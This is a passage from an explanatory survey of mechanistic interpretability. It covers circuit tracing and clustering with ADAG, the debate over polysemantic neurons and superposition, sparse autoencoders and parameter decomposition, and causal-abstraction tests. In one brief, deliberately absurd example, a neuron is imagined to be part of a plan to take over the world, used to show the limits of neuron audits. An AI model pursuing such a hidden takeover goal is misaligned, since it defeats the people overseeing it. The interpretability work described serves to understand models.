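A third task was to find opposites in nine languages. The researchers found hundreds of neurons linked to a particular language and dozens linked to a word's meaning or to a quality such as temperature. No single neuron represented "opposite" the way the layer-23 neuron represented "say a capital", so some tasks may not have a short list of powerful neurons.

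### Automating the explanation

A list of 257 neurons is too long to interpret by hand for every question. *ADAG*, by the same four researchers, replaces the selection of 23 neurons with an automatic procedure. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also notes that methods increasingly find circuits automatically, but explaining them still largely requires people.

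ADAG first traces the circuit with RelP. It then describes each neuron on each prompt with two lists of numbers. One lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other lists how much the neuron contributed to each of the leading output tokens. These lists approximately measure the receptive and projective fields from the first section, but only on those prompts.

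Next, ADAG groups neurons that are similar in both respects. It measures the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for opposites, and replaces negative values with zero. If p is the similarity of the inputs and q the similarity of the outputs, the overall similarity on a prompt is their harmonic mean,

2pq / (p + q).

Two neurons with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 score only 0.18, although the average of p and q is 0.5, so a close match on one side can't make up for a poor match on the other. The stripe detectors A and C in the zebra network have opposite effects on the logit, so ADAG would give them a similarity of zero. When ADAG grouped neurons into 64 clusters on the state-capital questions, almost no pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on all the outputs. When standard clustering methods were applied to both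 lists joined together, 10 to 23 per cent of pairs did.

Finally, a language model writes one description of what activates each cluster and another of what the cluster promotes. A second model predicts the numbers from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. On clusters that people had selected earlier, the language model's descriptions of inputs scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for a human expert's. For descriptions of outputs, the language model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The comparison isn't quite fair to the expert, because the language model's result was the best of 20 attempts and another language model did the scoring. A description that helps a model make predictions may also not be the clearest one for a person.

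Arora and colleagues then ran the entire procedure on the state-capital questions. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. The table shows what happened when they set one cluster's activations to zero.

| Cluster switched off | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | 96.5% |
| Capital city first token | Texas | 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin | 52.7% |
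| Capital city initiation | Austin | 87.9% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin | 98.4% |

Switching off the "capital city first token" cluster had the same kind of effect as switching off the single neuron in layer 23, and the model gave the state instead of its capital. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent, as if the model had partly lost the information about which state was needed. The "not southern capitals" cluster works against the answer, and switching it off slightly raised the answer's probability.

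These results are more persuasive than the earlier steering because the procedure chose the neurons and the researchers used the same intervention on every cluster. They are also more modest, since only one of the 25 clusters reported for this question changed the top answer when switched off, and most had almost no effect. Several clusters had labels about other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids", which suggests that the tracing keeps many neurons that matter little or whose loss other neurons compensate for. Removing one cluster at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

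A question about Georgia is a useful test of a label because the model appears to get it wrong. When clusters were switched off one at a time, the model's top answer was usually "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta". Switching off a cluster labelled "state name bias" raised the probability of "Atlanta" to 43.6 per cent and made it the top answer. Someone who had only the labels could have predicted which cluster to remove.

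A person still has to choose the number of clusters for ADAG, and a different number would divide the neurons differently. But ADAG is fast enough for large sets of questions. It traced the circuits for all 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors. The researchers also ran it on Qwen3 32B, a model four times the size of Llama 3.1 8B, and on prompts that led Llama to give unsafe medical advice. Changing the activations of some clusters made such advice more or less common.

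## Is the single neuron the right unit?

The Llama circuits are made of single neurons, so an explanation based on them can be no clearer than the meaning of each neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things with no obvious connection. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In one small language model, a neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If such a neuron adds 2 to a logit, it is unclear which of its meanings accounts for the increase.

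The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which implies that neurons are the wrong unit and led much of the field to train second networks to find better units. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire helped propose the hypothesis, but he argued in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that it was mostly wrong.

### More features than neurons

The argument for superposition starts from the premise that a network represents each feature, or property of its input, as a direction in its activations. For example, a cat in a photograph moves the activations in one direction and a violin moves them in another. The second premise is that a network would benefit from representing far more features than it has neurons. The third is that features are sparse, so any one photograph contains very few of them. If these premises are true, a network can do better by letting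 features share neurons than by giving some features their own neurons and dropping the rest. Features that share a neuron can be unrelated, as long as they rarely occur together.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, cat, car and violin:

h₁ = cat + violin

h₂ = car + violin

The next layer can recover the features by computing

cat = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), car = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), violin = h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

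| Image | h₁ | h₂ | Cat | Car | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme fails only when a cat and a car appear together, which the network misclassifies as a violin. If that combination is rare, representing three features with two neurons causes almost no errors.

The neurons' contributions are harder to interpret. Suppose an image contains a cat with strength 3 and a violin with strength 1. Then h₁ is 4, h₂ is 1, and the cat score is 4 − 1 = 3. Neuron 1 contributes 4 and neuron 2 contributes −1, so neuron 2 seems to suppress cats. In fact, its −1 only cancels the 1 that the violin added to neuron 1. If we divide the score by feature instead, the cat contributes 3 and the violin contributes 0. In general, if feature k has strength fₖ and adds dⱼₖ × fₖ to neuron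 j, whose gradient is gⱼ, the neuron's contribution is

gⱼ × hⱼ = Σₖ gⱼ × dⱼₖ × fₖ,

with one term for every feature that uses the neuron. The neuron's contribution gives only the total.

However, a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one possible explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things, and lists three others. One is that a network has enough neurons for its features, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. If a cat moves two neurons by (1, 1) and a car moves them by (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only two features to represent. Features may also not correspond to straight directions, or the network may build its representations from parts that aren't separate features. It is plausible that networks need more features than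 they have neurons, but nobody has a list of a network's features to count.

### Why the neuron axes are special

The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes changes what a layer computes. Suppose two neurons receive the sums 1 and −1. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). But if we rotated the axes of a transformer's main stream, we could adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would behave exactly as before.

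A neuron is therefore a natural place to intervene, and we don't have to train anything to find it. But it may not represent a single feature. In the example above, neither neuron would do so even if we gave each one a ReLU, which would change nothing because neither sum is ever negative. The ReLUs in the next layer also let the network separate the features again, so nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special and also makes it practical for features to share them.

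### Features from a second network

A sparse autoencoder trained on a layer's activations h tries to undo the sharing. Its dictionary directions dₖ, with strengths zₖ, rebuild h up to an error ε:

h = Σₖ zₖ dₖ + ε.

With the cat and violin, h is (4, 1). A dictionary that contains the three feature directions can rebuild this correctly as a cat and a violin, 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), or incorrectly as a cat and a car, 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1). Training penalises the total strength, so it favours the correct version, whose total is 4 rather than 5. The cat feature then contributes 3 to the cat score, and the violin feature contributes 0.

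Sparse autoencoders can also split polysemantic neurons in real networks into cleaner features, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) showed for some neurons in InceptionV1.

The first problem is that the features' contributions add up to the full change in output only if the error ε, which has no interpretation, also counts as a unit. Olmo and colleagues found that the effect of a disturbance depends heavily on its direction, so even a small error can have a large effect.

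The features also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the network. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one "dog" feature with several for different breeds, so the number of causes behind an output depends on the size of the dictionary. Feature absorption is worse for causal claims. A dictionary might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". The autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by including the first-letter information in the "snake" feature, and the general feature then doesn't activate on that word. Ablating the general feature therefore has no effect on "snake", even if the model uses the first letter.

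Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's 2026 summary, describes the disappointment that followed the early successes. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on some standard measures, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned.

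A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, instead of reconstructing the block's activations. It also uses only a few active features at a time. The Claude study of Dallas and Austin used features of this kind. Because a transcoder replaces the block's computation with a simpler one, researchers can trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. But the transcoder may produce the right output in a different way from the original block, and then the traced path exists only in the replacement. Researchers can intervene in the original model to test whether the path predicts the model's behaviour.

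### Groups of neurons and pieces of weights

Studying groups of neurons, such as contribution modes, doesn't require replacing the network, and the contributions of a group's members can be added up. Grouping helps when a feature's neurons represent little else, but not in the cat and violin example, where the smallest group that contains the whole violin feature is the entire layer.

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. It splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces,

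W = W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …,

and adjusts them until the network needs only a few pieces on any one input. In the example, the weights from the cat to the two neurons are (1, 0), those from the car are (0, 1), and those from the violin are (1, 1). Each feature's weights can form one piece. Removing the violin piece switches off the violin in both neurons and leaves the cat and the car intact, which removing a neuron can't do.

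Goodfire published a version of parameter decomposition in May 2026. As long as the pieces add up to the original weights, the method leaves no unexplained error, and it can be applied to attention, which has no MLP-style neurons. However, the weights can be split in endless ways, and the choice of split depends on a second round of training and how that training defines a simple piece. Parameter decomposition therefore has some of the same arbitrariness as sparse autoencoders. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect one tool to work best everywhere. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, and suggests parameter decomposition for attention and a method based on learned features for the main stream.

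One can also train a network to have clearer units from the start. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and a circuit can be small enough to draw. Researchers at OpenAI built small language models this way. The circuits consist of the network's own parts and need no approximation. But a sparse network takes much more compute to train to the same ability, and explaining it doesn't explain an ordinary model already in use.

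### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata argues that most of these substitutes may be unnecessary. He had co-written the work that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and for years he regarded it as a mixture of unrelated things. When he looked at it again, he saw a detector of V shapes. The same neuron, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports, also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while round shapes push it the other way. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it is active for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These examples matter because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". (Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, as HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box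 Assumptions* reports, with the V shape as what they have in common.)

He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, and during training each new pattern it detects grows out of an earlier one. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would find no connection. Superposition also produces neurons with several meanings, but those meanings are unrelated.

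Cammarata attributes much of what is still hard to interpret in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He estimates that 99 to 100 per cent are with later improvements to the architecture, even with the same model size and training data. This counts strongly against the idea that InceptionV1 simply had too few neurons. But the result covers only the last layer, so it doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, and the curve-detector study found that autoencoders helped in InceptionV1's early layers.

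For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. An MLP activation in this kind of model can be negative, so a neuron can add its output vector to the main stream or subtract it. If adding the vector raises "hot" and lowers "cold", subtracting it does the reverse.

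Counting poles makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. If each pole had a 90 per cent chance of having one main job, independently of the other, only 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at both poles, and those two jobs might be unrelated. The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent of poles is also a large number in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, each with two poles, so between 65,000 and 131,000 poles are unexplained.

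The other audit covered GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata interpreted 1.7 per cent of them in 2023, when he was at OpenAI. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The definition could explain much of it, because a neuron with "one main meaning" can also have minor ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is important, warns that the field did not see a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent. Those figures come from different models and different standards.

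### How loose is "one main job"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised this objection to the essay. IBTimes UK reported that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

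One can be too generous in crediting a neuron with a single concept. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic response to the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, and then reveals that they are all made in Italy. With enough ingenuity, one could find a link like this for almost any list. The link is informative only if it predicts what else will activate the neuron and what won't.

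Some of Cammarata's cases pass a test of this kind. In one frontier model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", but also to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali and found words with "pr" in both, a connection that was there before anyone had thought of it.

He answers the charge of looseness by arguing that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron whose meanings are grouped because they are similar in how the network handles them. This argument risks being circular, because if sharing a neuron is enough to show that two things are similar for the network, no neuron could ever count as evidence of superposition. The similarity needs independent evidence, such as whether later layers use the neuron in the same way for each meaning.

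*Curve detectors*, an older paper from the original work on InceptionV1, made the stricter claim that the model's curve neurons had no meaningful second function. Its evidence included images from the whole range of activation strengths, not just those that activated the neurons most, and the paper concluded that any second function would have to be rare. The stricter claim requires this wider range because offshoots and minor meanings often appear at low activations. Claiming that a neuron has one main function is therefore much weaker than claiming it has no others.

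Nanda also worries that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The problem is the same as in the AND gate, where the output depends on a combination.

Cammarata expects the problem to get easier as more of a network is understood, because each neuron one understands limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". Auditing neurons separately can't settle whether the idea is right, because a network can be very complicated even if each of its neurons is easy to understand.

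### Responses and effects

Most of the essay's best-known examples, including the V shapes, "iy" and "pr", are input patterns that neurons respond to. They show that a neuron's responses may have more in common than people had noticed, but the stripe detectors in the zebra network responded identically and had opposite effects. Cammarata now thinks of neurons less as detectors and more as control flow, and considers it better to ask "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out". Because this view is about neurons' effects, it needs evidence from circuits and interventions.

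The technical paper he promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came out on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that MLP neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. To get from a neuron's responses to its effects, they cluster the subcircuits it takes part in. These clusters, called modes, represent the neuron's different roles. Unlike CODEC's modes, each belongs to a single neuron. One neuron has a main mode for "Colorado" and a rare one for "tornado". The two words are unrelated in meaning but share an ending, so the neuron could be an example of an offshoot.

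Tigges and colleagues also compare neurons with random directions, as Bau and colleagues had done for image networks. The comparison is essential here because a language model that writes descriptions may find a plausible one for almost anything. Tigges and colleagues' tests of the descriptions include predicting which texts activate a neuron and writing new texts that should, but these still test what a neuron responds to rather than how it affects the output. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. It has held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

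The most direct evidence about effects comes from outside Goodfire, in a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output, and tests its account by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, although it has a single, simple effect on the output. Its automatic description, which is based on activations, does not mention John.

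In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's contribution on a given input therefore usually has one interpretation, which makes calculated contributions easier to interpret. The result is weaker evidence against superposition, which assumes that unrelated concepts rarely appear together. In the two-neuron example, removing neuron 1 lowers the cat score on an image of a cat and the violin score on an image of a violin, but it lowers both only when a cat and a violin appear in the same image.

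Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds up, "John" written in one layer still means "John" several layers later, and one can compare the contributions of neurons in different layers. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to that fact. A single neuron may therefore be a good unit for describing a contribution but too small to explain how a model remembers something.

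Neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features, which supports the same conclusion. In a second set of experiments, reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. As detectors, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally better than searches for keywords or similar passages. For steering, adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

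## What must a decomposition satisfy to count as a causal explanation?

Dividing an output among neurons, groups of neurons or learned features produces a list of causes, and the methods described so far can disagree about that list. On the OR gate, for instance, each neuron has a contribution of 1/2, but removing either one alone does not change the output. Philosophers have asked what a causal claim must specify and what turns a list of causes into an explanation, and interpretability researchers have developed some of the philosophers' answers into tests.

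### What a causal claim about a neuron has to specify

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defined causes in terms of interventions. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if one could change Y by changing X while leaving alone everything that affects Y by another route. *Causal Abstraction* applies this view to neural networks. Similarly, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states that a network has a particular causal structure if certain statements about the effects of interventions are true of it.

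Testing the claim that a channel of ResNet-50 helps the network recognise spiders requires a contrast, such as between the channel's activation on a photograph of a spider and its average activation. The contrast must also matter to the rest of the network. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, if later neurons respond only to whether a channel's activation is above 2, an activation of 5 matters because it is above 2, and lowering it to 3 would have no effect.

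The change must also be confined to the channel. This is much easier in a network than in a brain or an economy. Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that a network is a closed system, so no unobserved variable can confound the result. Retraining the network without the channel would violate this condition because it would also change other weights.

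A causal claim needs to state which output it explains, such as the "black widow" logit. It should also predict the results of interventions not used to construct it, because any account can be adjusted to fit the experiments it came from. Arora and colleagues' work on subject–verb agreement meets the second condition fairly well. They chose neurons by a gradient calculation and then tested the choice with ablations on new sentences, although these followed the same patterns as the old ones.

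### Parts and their organisation

A list of neurons could satisfy all of these conditions without explaining much. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver argued that an explanation of a mechanism should describe its parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Ablation supplies only part of such an explanation. *Causal Abstraction* notes that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept but do not describe how the model uses it.

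Removing a component can show that a behavior depends on it without showing what the component does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the chip of an early home computer while it ran video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose removal stopped one game but not the others. Each transistor is a switch in a small circuit that does something general, such as adding two numbers. Calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because it is specific to that game only in that the other games happen not to need its circuit.

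The removals were proper interventions, and their results were correct, but the behaviour that stops when a part is removed does not establish the part's function. The same is true of the channels that ResNet-50 needs to recognise black widows. They may detect something like thin dark legs, which matter more for black widows than for the comparison classes.

Circuits with connections come closer to what Craver asked for. The account of how Llama handles "The secretaries near the cars" assigns different jobs to different neurons, from detecting the plural noun to preparing the verb, and gives the order in which they act. An experimenter could test each job separately, for example by replacing the activations at "secretaries" with those from "secretary" and checking whether the later verb neurons change as predicted.

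### Is a path-integrated contribution causal?

Melander and colleagues call a unit's contribution "a direct causal measure". They usually calculate it with conductance, which moves in steps from the baseline to the actual image, multiplies the change in a neuron's activation at each step by the gradient, and adds up the products.

Each product approximates the effect of a small intervention, because the gradient measures how the output changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly and the rest of the layer is held fixed. But each step uses a different input, usually a dimmed version of the photograph, and the activations of all the other neurons also change between steps. In general, therefore, no single intervention on the neuron would have an effect equal to the sum of the products.

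The difference can be large enough to reverse the sign. Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the output is

y = h₁ + 3h₂ − 2h₁h₂.

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. The contributions are

c₁ = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α²) dα = 1/3 and c₂ = ∫₀¹ (3 − 2α) × 2α dα = 5/3,

which add up to 2, as completeness requires. The table compares them with the result of setting each neuron to its baseline of 0 while the other stays at 1.

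| Neuron | Contribution | Output without it | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | +1/3 | 3 | +1 |
| h₂ | +5/3 | 1 | −1 |

Melander and colleagues write that ablating a unit with a positive contribution should lower the output. Here h₁'s contribution is positive, but removing h₁ raises the output. A small increase in h₁ raises the output when h₂ is below 1/2 and lowers it when h₂ is above 1/2. For most of the path, h₂ is below 1/2, so h₁'s contribution is positive. On the actual input, h₂ is 1, so h₁ lowers the output.

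Contributions do equal the effects of interventions in some cases. If the neurons don't interact in their effect on the output, a neuron's contribution is exactly the change that its removal would cause, with the sign reversed. The sum over a whole layer is also the effect of an intervention. *Causal Abstraction* points out that if one uses the layer's activations on a second input as the baseline, the integrated gradients of all its neurons add up to the effect of replacing the entire layer with those activations. (It also notes that this would be an inefficient way to find the effect, since one could simply replace the layer and run the network.)

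A neuron's contribution is therefore its share of the effect of changing the whole layer. The network determines the total effect, but how it is divided among the neurons depends on the path, so two complete methods could divide the output of the AND gate differently. The contribution can fairly be called a "causal measure" to the extent that its calculation uses the network's actual dependence on the neuron, which an activation does not reflect. Calling it "direct" overstates it if that means the number is the effect of changing the neuron alone.

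### What the ablation tests confirm

The reply to this objection is that contributions are useful in practice. When Melander and colleagues removed channels chosen from contribution modes, the damage was more specific to the target class than when they removed channels chosen from activation modes. Even if the objection to the calculation holds, these removals are interventions in Woodward's sense, and they are good evidence that contributions help to find channels that matter for a class.

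The ranking could be right even if the sizes were wrong. Suppose the method assigns three channels contributions of 4, 2 and 1, but removing them lowers the logit by 10, 9 and 0.1 respectively. The order is correct, but the sizes are far off. The experiments also remove many channels at once and average over many images, so they would not reveal a channel whose contribution has the wrong sign on a few images. A test that removes the top channels also cannot detect an important channel that the method has ranked near the bottom.

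The preservation test has a different problem, because a network could pass it by giving the same answer to every image. Melander and colleagues describe the channels they kept as sufficient for classification, but they measured only accuracy on images of the target class and of other classes. A damaged network that answered "black widow" to every photograph would score 100 per cent on black widows and zero on everything else. To rule this out, they would also need to measure how often the network gives that answer to photographs of other things.

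One could test the contributions themselves by removing single channels on single images and comparing each change in the logit with the channel's contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran nearly this test, and activation times gradient, the simpler method, did better than conductance. Activation times gradient also gives the right sign in the example above, where the contribution of h₁ would be −1.

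### Swapping the parts of a sum

A neuron's contribution is a single number, so two neurons that compute different things can have the same contribution. Geiger and colleagues instead start from an algorithm that the network might be following. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, which it might do by adding x and y first and then adding z. If so, it should store x + y at some location L₁ and z at another, L₂. On the input (1, 2, 3), with a baseline of zero, L₁ contributes 1 + 2 = 3 to the output and L₂ also contributes 3, even though L₁ combines two numbers and L₂ only passes one along.

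To test for this difference, the researchers use an interchange intervention, which is another name for activation patching. They copy the activations at L₁ from a run on a second input, called the source, into a run on the original input, called the base. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other possibilities lead to other outputs:

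| What L₁ supplies to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| x only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Even if a probe could also read z from L₁, the output would still be 12 as long as the later layers don't use that information.

If every swap at L₁ and L₂ gives the result the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. More generally, researchers match each variable in the algorithm with a group of neurons, and each value of the variable with a set of activations. They can leave out neurons that aren't matched with any variable. The remaining neurons must respond to interventions in the same way as the algorithm.

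This condition rules out some descriptions that fit the network's behaviour perfectly. For example, *Causal Abstraction* describes a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Its hidden neurons are ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b), and it outputs half their sum. For (5, 3), this is (2 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 5. One seemingly natural description is that the first two neurons determine which number is larger and the network then outputs that number. This gives the right output for every pair, but it fails when the first two neurons' activations are replaced with those from another pair, such as (1, 4). Because the second number is larger in (1, 4), the description predicts that the network will output the second number of the original pair, 3. The actual output is (0 + 3 + 8) / 2 = 5.5, because the two neurons encode the size of the gap between the numbers as well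 as its direction, and the network adds half the gap to half the sum.

### Measuring partial agreement

Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as a search for approximate causal abstraction. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

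A score above zero isn't necessarily evidence for the algorithm. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If L₁ supplied only x, a swap would give the predicted output for the 10 per cent of pairs in which the base and source have the same y. If L₁ had no effect, the score would be 6.7 per cent, because the two inputs sometimes have the same x + y. Agreement by chance is much more common when the only possible outputs are "true" and "false".

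The average can also hide where an algorithm fails. An accuracy of 95 per cent could mean occasional errors on all kinds of input or complete failure on one rare kind. *Causal Abstraction* therefore lets researchers choose which interventions count and how to combine the errors, and mentions using the largest error instead of the average. It notes that, for safety, people may need a perfectly accurate account on some inputs but accept less accuracy on others.

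In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues tested language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not", as in "every baker eats no bread". A logical algorithm computes the correct answers phrase by phrase, so the researchers could look for its intermediate steps inside the models. A model based on BERT answered 88.5 per cent of the test questions correctly and partly matched the algorithm's causal structure. A simpler network scored 46.3 per cent and showed no such structure. The comparison makes it more plausible that the structure helps the BERT-based model answer correctly, though the two models also differ in size, design and earlier training.

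### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable changes the output as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead changes everything that should not matter under the hypothesis and checks that the output stays the same. For the network that adds three numbers, the hypothesis is that L₁ matters only through x + y and L₂ only through z. So for the input (1, 2, 3), the output should stay the same if we replace the activations at L₁ with those from (3, 0, 8), where x + y is also 3, and the activations at L₂ with those from (7, 7, 3), where z is also 3.

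If the hypothesis is correct, the output is still 6. But if L₁ supplies x alone and L₂ supplies y + z, the output becomes 3 + 10 = 13. The full procedure works backwards from the output through every connection in the network. For connections that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, it uses activations from randomly chosen inputs. The score is the proportion of its performance that the network keeps.

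Causal scrubbing can detect that a hypothesis leaves out something important, but it can also pass one that includes unnecessary detail. Suppose someone claims that L₁ depends on the exact values of x and y, when it depends only on their sum. Causal scrubbing then permits only replacements with the same x and y as the original input, so the output stays at 6 and the claim passes.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

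Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation can pass tests like these. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They tried both of the usual research strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. The other is to begin with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. Neither strategy gave a unique answer:

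- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- A single circuit had several consistent interpretations.
- More than one algorithm passed every interchange intervention.
- A single algorithm matched several different sets of neurons.

Suppose the network that adds three numbers has three hidden neurons that copy x, y and z, and an output neuron that adds them up. Replacing the first two neurons' activations with those from a source input (x′, y′, z′) always gives x′ + y′ + z, as expected if the network adds x and y first. Replacing the last two always gives x + y′ + z′, as if it adds y and z first. Both algorithms score 100 per cent, but the network computes neither intermediate sum, because it adds all three numbers in one step.

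The test would have distinguished between the algorithms in a different network. If one hidden neuron held x + y and another held z, no swap could produce x + y′ + z′, because x would not be available separately from y. The second algorithm would fail the test. How much the test can rule out therefore depends on the network, and a perfect score is stronger evidence if the researchers have tried rival algorithms and found that they fail.

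Philosophers have long accepted that one thing can have several good explanations, because people ask different questions about it or want different amounts of detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule out these differences by fixing both the behaviour to be explained and the type of explanation, so that the remaining explanations would be real rivals. One of the responses they discuss is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or allows people to control it. On this view, two accounts can disagree about which pair of numbers the network adds first and both be acceptable, provided that people only make swaps whose results both accounts predict correctly. People who want to know what the network actually does will need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree.

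The experiments show that more than one explanation can pass the tests. But they used tiny networks and logical functions, so they can't show how many alternative explanations a large language model would have. There may also be alternatives to the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement. Because that circuit's completeness was nearly perfect, an alternative that shares none of its neurons is unlikely. A circuit that shares most of them but divides the computation differently is still possible.

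One could also train a network to follow a chosen algorithm by using interchange interventions during training, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* does. If the training succeeded, the chosen account would be correct by this standard, but others could be too, as the hidden layer that copies its inputs shows.

### When the mapping does the work

So far, each variable has corresponded to a group of neurons. But a network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and other colleagues, therefore rotates the layer's axes before each swap and rotates them back afterwards. It uses gradient descent to find the rotation for which the swaps best match the algorithm.

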